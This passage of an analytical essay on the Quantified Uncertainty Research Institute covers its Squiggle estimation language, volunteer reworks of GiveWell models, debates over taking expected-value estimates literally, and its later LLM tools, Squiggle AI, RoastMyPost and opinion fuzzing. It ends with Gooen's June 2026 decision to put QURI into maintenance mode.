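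The exercise took 20 to 40 hours in all, including Sempere's own time, or roughly three to five hours per grant. He estimated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could rate every grant in effective altruism this way. For important decisions, however, he recommended slower methods that set out how a project is supposed to have its effect.

His example of a slower method was a quick model of GovAI. He supposed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that the AI company DeepMind would then be the builder. He supposed that GovAI would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by that 5-point increase gives 0.162%, but Sempere reported 0.081%. He then replaced his figures with ranges and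 reported 0.52%. The means of those ranges multiply to about 0.05%, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

At the prices Sempere used for reducing existential risk, a 0.05% reduction would be worth $0.5 billion to $5 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $430,000 grant to GovAI would still look outstanding. Readers can find these slips because every step is written out, which was his argument for this kind of model. But the most important number, the five-point improvement, is still a guess. He based it mainly on GovAI's Allan Dafoe having taken a senior strategy job at DeepMind.

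### Who used Squiggle

The most promising early user was the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It had begun experimenting with Squiggle to estimate the value of grants, which was close to the use QURI wanted most. The fund shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022, three months after QURI announced the experiment.

Volunteers did more with the detailed spreadsheets that GiveWell uses to recommend global health charities. Sam Nolan spent about 40 hours on *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, which used Squiggle to rebuild GiveWell's model of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. He calculated the uncertainty of each input where there was enough data, and otherwise guessed it with Sempere's help. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao then spent about 300 hours doing the same for GiveWell's top charities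 and entered the result in a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work.

*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* reported that the average estimates had changed only very slightly. The models were deliberately kept close to GiveWell's own, so this is a fair test of what the distributions added by themselves. Nolan came to think that upper and lower estimates for the top charities wouldn't influence any real decision. He thought Squiggle was a long way from matching Google Sheets, which anyone can read, edit and trust to be stable. A commenter from the Happier Lives Institute, which does similar analyses, supported the work but wrote that its advocates had to show it was "worth the additional time and effort", not merely better.

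Squiggle's value may have been hard to demonstrate at GiveWell, because analysts there already had explicit models and comparatively good evidence. Longtermist funders rarely had either, so they had more to gain from Squiggle, but they also had less data to put into a model.

Reuse did happen on a small scale. *Adding quantified uncertainty to GiveWell's cost* took code directly from Nolan's notebook for its model of the Against Malaria Foundation. Rethink Priorities, which later became QURI's fiscal sponsor, developed squigglepy, which brings Squiggle's features to the widely used language Python. This suggests that some professional researchers were interested in the ideas but preferred not to learn a new language. QURI's *USD1,000 Squiggle Experimentation Challenge* (2022) offered prizes for experiments, and a later version that used AI to write the models made Squiggle easier for non-programmers.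 None of these is a known case of a funder moving money because of a Squiggle model.

### Should a funder take the estimates literally?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, had argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take rough estimates of expected value at face value. They should combine each estimate with what they already believe about how good projects of that kind usually are, and the less reliable the estimate, the closer they should stay to that starting belief. Otherwise they will favour the projects with the most exaggerated estimates.

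Suppose she thinks most projects fall within a factor of three of a typical one. One analyst tells her that project A is 100 times as good as typical, but his method is often wrong by a factor of 10. Another tells her that project B is 10 times as good, using a method that is usually right to within a factor of two. For each project, she averages the analyst's estimate with her starting belief in logarithms, weighting each by its precision. A's estimate gets about 20% of the weight and B's about 70%, with her starting belief getting the rest in each case. She then estimates that A is 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5 times as good as typical and B is 10^0.7 ≈ 5.0 times as good, so she ranks B higher despite its lower initial estimate.

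Writing ranges instead of single numbers doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. The ranges "100 to 1000" and "10 to 10,000" both have a median of about 316, but the mean of the first is about 404 and the mean of the second is about 2,870. An analyst who widens her range from the first to the second because she knows less makes the project look about seven times as valuable. Squiggle wouldn't correct this, because at launch it couldn't do Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating a starting belief with evidence. She could build the correction into the model by hand if she knew she needed it.

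The best reply is that a funder who refuses to write down an estimate still makes one when she chooses which projects to fund. Her intuitions may be as inconsistent as those of Sempere's participants, and her colleagues have no written estimate to check. Karnofsky's argument is also compatible with using explicit estimates as one input among several. But it is a strong reason not to rank longtermist projects by expected value and fund those at the top, at least while the same person can use two methods and get ranges that don't overlap.

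### The cost of rating colleagues

Estimates of this kind can also upset people, and Gooen wrote on QURI's site that this made effective altruists reluctant to rate some projects publicly. The community is small, so raters may later want grants or jobs from the people they rate. One early attempt to assess research after the fact covered only Gooen's own posts. The evaluator had first asked other researchers as well, but found Gooen particularly accessible and agreeable.

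Relative values make the problem worse, because a table of ratios shows exactly which projects rank above any given one and by how much. Sempere did publish the ratings of named grants, including the poor ratings, but the grants were four years old by then, and he identified the raters only by number in the results.

Gooen suggested "evaluation consent policies" as an early idea, presumably statements in which organisations would say what public assessment they would accept. These would protect evaluators from some of the anger, but the weakest projects have the least reason to agree. A funder could instead commission ratings and keep them private. Squiggle Hub later added private models, though at first every model was public. Private ratings can still improve the funder's grants, but without the outside checking that was one of QURI's main reasons for building Squiggle. Such checking would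 have caught a tenfold error in Sempere's GovAI model.

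## Language models as estimators and reviewers, and the end of active work

Foretold depended on skilled forecasters, and Squiggle on analysts willing to learn a programming language. By 2024, language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, program and judge documents, could do a rough version of both jobs. Gooen had expected since 2018 that AI would eventually take over forecasting. In June 2024 he wrote that LLMs were starting to be useful for this, and that QURI and similar organisations should consider changing their plans. Of Gooen's 20 latest EA Forum posts up to June 2026, 11 have AI or LLMs in the title.

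### Estimates on demand

Gooen thought LLMs could do at least part of almost every step in producing a forecast, including writing the questions, collecting data, interviewing experts by email, making the estimate, drawing the charts and deciding afterwards what had happened. He added that an automated step could still be done badly or expensively, and he expected people and models to share the work for some time.

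If he was right, many features of a forecasting platform become unnecessary. Foretold needed prizes and scores because people have to be persuaded to try hard, but a trained model will answer whenever someone asks. An LLM could also replace the trusted evaluator. Gooen suggested questions such as whether a particular LLM system, averaged over 20 runs, will judge a project a failure in 2026. Forecasters could test the LLM beforehand by giving it imaginary evidence from the future, a process human reviewers would not tolerate for long. As with Samantha, though, forecasters who predicted the LLM's judgments well would reproduce its biases.

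When estimates cost less, a group can justify its budget by influencing less money. In the earlier example, a group costing $300,000 a year broke even with a funder who gave away $30 million. If LLMs cut the group's costs to $30,000, it would break even with a funder who gives away $3 million, though someone would still have to act on the estimates.

A commenter on Gooen's argument pressed this point. He could imagine LLMs answering clear questions accurately, but doubted that they could turn a decision into the right questions or find creative solutions to unique problems, and that anyone would use their answers in a "live" decision. Gooen replied that LLMs can come up with ideas too, and asked for a task that people would reliably do better. The commenter gave an example in which the United States has failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast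 gives it a 10% chance within a year. A new ambassador then visits every member of parliament, promises American goodwill to those who publicly support the deal, and gets it signed. The forecast may have been reasonable, but the useful contribution was the plan. The commenter suggested a test in which forecasters would get a mixed list of options, some from people and some from LLMs, to see which did better. This would be a good way to compare the ideas, but it wouldn't show whether a decision-maker would use them.

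Gooen thought the most likely way for projects in this area to fail was by having no impact. If models improved faster than the software built around them, the big AI companies might do all the useful work, and startups would take the obvious commercial opportunities. He also considered whether better reasoning tools would help AI companies build dangerous systems faster. He thought this was unlikely overall, because a company would have to become wiser about building AI without becoming much wiser about making it safe. This argument is weaker if companies are racing, since a company that understands the danger may carry on for fear of losing. Coefficient Giving considered the same risk when it asked for proposals in this area, and judged that the benefits were probably larger, partly because the sums were modest.

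### Forecasts submitted as programs

In May 2024, a month before Gooen set out this argument, QURI had proposed a more elaborate kind of forecasting platform. Forecasters would submit "scorable functions", which are short programs that return a probability or a distribution for any input the question allows. Suppose the question is whether an event will happen during 2024, and a forecaster wants to start at 90% and fall steadily to 10% by the end of the year if nothing happens. Instead of revising her forecast every week, she submits one line:

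probability = 0.9 − 0.8 × (fraction of the year that has passed)

The platform can calculate her forecast for any date, so readers can see in January that her forecast will be 50% by midsummer. It can score every version of the function once the answer is known. A function can also take several inputs. One sample question, which came close to QURI's main goal, asked how valuable a given person would consider each project funded by Open Philanthropy after 1,000 hours of reflection. Nobody will spend that long on every project, so a platform could check such a function only on a small sample, much as Foretold did with Van Nostrand.

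One commenter objected that most forecasters rely on intuition. He said his own view of life expectancy might be that the past 20 years' trend will continue, plus a three-year jump in rich countries when someone cures cancer around 2030, and that this sentence described his view better than any program would. Gooen gave a version of the sentence to an LLM tool that writes Squiggle, and the tool produced a usable function almost immediately.

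That answer also weakened the case for the proposal. If a model can turn a sentence into a function in seconds, a funder may as well ask the model directly. Gooen later wrote that he had become "much less enamored" of scorable functions for roughly this reason. He now expected people to ask LLMs for forecasts when they needed them, and thought rating the whole model would matter more than storing and scoring thousands of separate functions.

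### Squiggle AI

QURI released Squiggle AI in January 2025. It had found that even highly skilled experts struggled with the basic programming in Squiggle and Guesstimate and often made mistakes in their models. Squiggle AI wrote the model for them:

1. The user types a question in ordinary English.
2. The software sends it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, along with a long guide to Squiggle. Claude writes a first version of the code.
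3. The software runs the code. If there are errors, Claude tries to fix them, and the cycle repeats until the code runs.
4. If the user has asked for extra steps, Claude looks for suspicious results, revises the estimates and adds explanations.
5. The user sees the code next to its results and can change any assumption.

A run usually took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, cost $0.10 to $0.35 and produced 100 to 200 lines. In one example, the user asked whether $1 billion would do more good restoring Notre-Dame or going to the Against Malaria Foundation. The model estimated 8 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) for the charity, at about $125 each, and 9,000 for the cathedral, at about $111,000 each. The core of the calculation was 12 lines. Few effective altruists needed help with that choice, and QURI's argument depended on much closer comparisons, such as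 between two AI safety fellowships, where a wrong assumption could easily reverse the ranking.

Gooen reported that the time he needed to build a model fell from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. The roughly 20 people who attended QURI's three Squiggle workshops strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand. Over several months, 30 people outside the team ran it 168 times, which cost between $17 and $59 in total at QURI's prices. At least one user was doing prioritization research, improving his cost-effectiveness estimates for zakat, the Islamic obligation to give to charity, and for farm animal projects. Use was on a very small scale, and Gooen described early adoption as "modest but promising".

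QURI had no quantitative measure of how good the models were, and one would have been hard to get because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. QURI warned that the estimates were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that different runs of the same question often gave very different results. It advised users to generate two to four models per question and adjust them heavily. One sample model estimated the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI called clearly overconfident.

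QURI published that example to show that the tool would make estimates people avoid making. Gooen had noticed that Claude was often reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but would readily estimate the impact of each and rank them. This could help with rating colleagues' projects, since a model doesn't need a grant or a job from anyone it rates. But someone still has to publish the ratings and can expect the same complaints as before.

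The time savings also apply only to writing models. Sempere's slip in the GovAI model was easy to find because he had written out a handful of steps. A funder who receives 200 lines of code three minutes after asking a question has far more to check, and she can't ask the author what he meant. QURI had put a lot of work into displaying models clearly but still called this a significant challenge. Skilled labour was still scarce, and more of it now had to go into checking.

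### Using models to check documents

QURI's next tool, RoastMyPost, automated some of the checking. Gooen (2025) introduced it on 17 December, in *Announcing RoastMyPost*, as an experiment aimed mainly at posts from the EA Forum and LessWrong. A user submits a document and picks the checks to run. For most checks, the software splits the text into chunks and sends each one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model. The comments appear beside the text within about five minutes.

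| Check | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Searches the web, then judges each claim | Often lacks context |
| Fallacies | Looks for a list of common reasoning errors | Too critical |
| Forecasts | Makes its own forecast and flags large differences | Handles only yes-or-no forecasts with percentages |
| Arithmetic | Recalculates simple sums | Misses some of the sums it should check |
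| Links | Tests whether each linked page exists | Ignores whether the page supports the claim |

Gooen said that the rate of false alarms was significant and that nobody should treat the results as authoritative in public. Users reported false alarms too. Aidan Kankyoku said that the fact check had produced a false claim that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp, and that the fallacy check had flagged a sentence in his introduction as unsupported when most of his post went on to support it. Almost none of the flags he looked at seemed to call for an edit. A LessWrong user commenting on *Announcing RoastMyPost* had a better experience. The tool found two real problems, but it also wrongly flagged an introduction whose justification came later. He blamed the division of text into chunks, since a model given only the first half of an argument can't take the second half into account.

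A checker can be fairly accurate and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a post makes 50 factual claims and 2 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will on average raise 1.6 correct flags and 4.8 incorrect ones, so only a quarter of its flags are correct. These rates are invented, but false alarms make up a larger share of flags when the author is more careful, so a draft full of errors would benefit more from the checker.

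More computing would have fixed some of this. Gooen thought the fact check had misjudged another of Kankyoku's claims because it stopped after one short search. Getting it right, he thought, would have taken several more searches and cost more. He had also tried agents, which choose their own next steps, but found that they were much slower and more expensive and improved the results only a little.

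Even a perfect version of RoastMyPost would mostly have improved the execution of research, which Sempere had thought less important than prioritization. A funder can read an error-free report on a project and still not know whether that project is worth more than another.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

An LLM's answer to that harder question can change with the model or the wording, and sometimes for no visible reason. Two days after RoastMyPost, Gooen proposed a way to measure this variation in *Opinion Fuzzing* (2025). He suggested asking the same question many times while changing the model, the phrasing and the role the model plays, then studying both the average and the spread of the answers.

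In his worked example, the question is whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A single query to one model gives about 65%. Using every combination of 20 phrasings, five models and four roles (such as an energy analyst or a climate investor) gives 400 answers. In his imagined results, the median is 62%, but most answers range from 35% to 85%, and asking whether the target is "achievable" raises them by about 12 points. A single query would not show this variation. The 400 calls would have cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

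For a funder, the spread is a cheap warning. If two grants swap places when she rewords the question, she shouldn't rely on the ranking. A narrow spread is less informative, because the models share much of their training data and can all be wrong in the same direction. If each answer has a typical error of 10 percentage points and the errors of any two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of an average of n answers is

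10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/n)

If each answer's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 5 answers has a standard error of about 7.7 points, and the average of 400 has one of about 7.1. If the errors were independent, averaging 400 answers would reduce it to 0.5. *Opinion Fuzzing* lists two limitations: models may share errors, and simulated roles may not reproduce the disagreements of real experts.

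Gooen had built an early tool that collects and plots such answers. He tried it on the claim that there is at least a 10% chance that the United States will no longer count as a democracy by 2030 under an index published by *The Economist*. Showing the models an article on the subject changed many of their answers, while critical comments on the article had little effect. The tool could not determine whether the changes were justified.

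Averaging does work for ordinary forecasts. *Opinion Fuzzing* cites a survey of the prize winners in a late-2024 Metaculus competition between forecasting bots, in which 76% had called a model repeatedly and taken the mean or median. Coefficient Giving, whose request for proposals closed in February 2026, rated AI forecasters close to the pooled forecasts of non-experts and expected them soon to match or beat the best superforecasters. The second claim was a prediction, but models have become considerably stronger since. These comparisons use questions that eventually get a clear answer. Beating superforecasters on elections and inflation wouldn't show that a model can tell which of two fellowships does more for the next few centuries, though its estimate would still be worth considering.

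### Longterm Wiki

Gooen's last large experiment, Longterm Wiki, applied LLMs directly to longtermist strategy. It is a reference site about AI safety, effective altruist organisations and their funders, written entirely by LLMs. It is meant to represent something like the median longtermist view, and it rates its pages by importance and contains many numerical estimates. A basic page cost about $3 to $6 to produce and a better one $10 to $30. Gooen warned readers that any percentage or letter grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess.

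In 2026, the Foresight Institute supported his work on using LLMs to evaluate longtermist strategy and prioritization documents, and called the wiki his main current project. That work was much closer to QURI's original aim than checking spelling in blog posts. A wiki like this could give a new grantmaker a quick overview of an unfamiliar field. But a guess looks more authoritative in a reference work than in a chat window, and a median view is least useful to a funder looking for projects the median longtermist has overlooked.

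### Why active work stopped

Gooen announced on 19 June 2026 that QURI was moving into maintenance mode. He had felt particularly constrained by computing budgets, he had become more worried about short timelines (the possibility that very powerful AI is only a few years away), and Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety. After a lot of deliberation, he decided the job had a higher expected value than continuing QURI, and he started the following week. He thought a full-time return to QURI was possible but unlikely.

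Individual runs cost cents, but checking whether they were any good was expensive, which helps explain the complaint about computing. QURI had put off building formal tests for Squiggle AI largely because they would be complex and expensive to run, and better fact-checking needed more searches for every claim.

Short timelines weaken the case for tools in particular, because a tool repays its cost over years of use. A tool that produces $100,000 of gains a year is worth $1 million over ten years but only $300,000 if everything changes after three. Short timelines could also be a reason to hurry, since good judgment is worth more when decisions are bigger, but that favours tools that funders already use.

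The four or more years of maintenance funding will keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost running, with security updates but no major changes. Gooen said that impactful researchers still used Guesstimate and Squiggle. QURI is formally closing Foretold and Metaforecast, which have not worked for some time. Gooen's announcement doesn't mention Longterm Wiki.

QURI's funding had been uncertain for years. The first grant was $90,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for Foretold. According to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page, by June 2022 QURI had also received $200,000 from the Future Fund and more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations mainly from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list shows that $461,000 of its funding came in a single round in 2022. Its next listed grant to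 QURI was $62,000 in 2024, and it lists none for 2025 or 2026. These grants come to just over $1 million, not counting support from Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and individual donors.

In the comments on his announcement, Gooen wrote that the Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had been interested in this kind of work, but "both closed fairly quickly". Most effective altruist funders now concentrated on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. These changes don't fully explain the outcome, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $750,000 for Metaculus in 2025 but listed no grant to QURI that year. The list doesn't show whether QURI applied.

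Asked why Squiggle and Guesstimate hadn't become businesses, Gooen said the market was small and he wasn't sure Squiggle now offered enough to a large company, especially as stronger LLMs were changing the trade-offs around decision tools. The same doubt applies to researchers, who can ask a general-purpose model for an estimate without opening Squiggle. Coefficient Giving had still seen room for nonprofits, because it expected AI companies to fix glaring factual errors but leave subtler biases that don't hurt sales. Finding those biases requires carefully testing models' judgments, which is closer to opinion fuzzing than to writing another estimation language.

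One commenter, Dawn Drescher, offered to take over QURI and guessed that her plans would need about $1 million over two years. She thought the shortage of grantmakers was exaggerated, and that funders could expand their capacity at least a hundredfold by hiring obvious candidates and paying for projects after they succeed. If she is right, the judgment QURI had tried to extend since 2019 was less scarce than it seemed. Gooen was happy to advise her but saw little to take over beyond the two main programs, because QURI had no staff, little intellectual property and a name known only in a small community.
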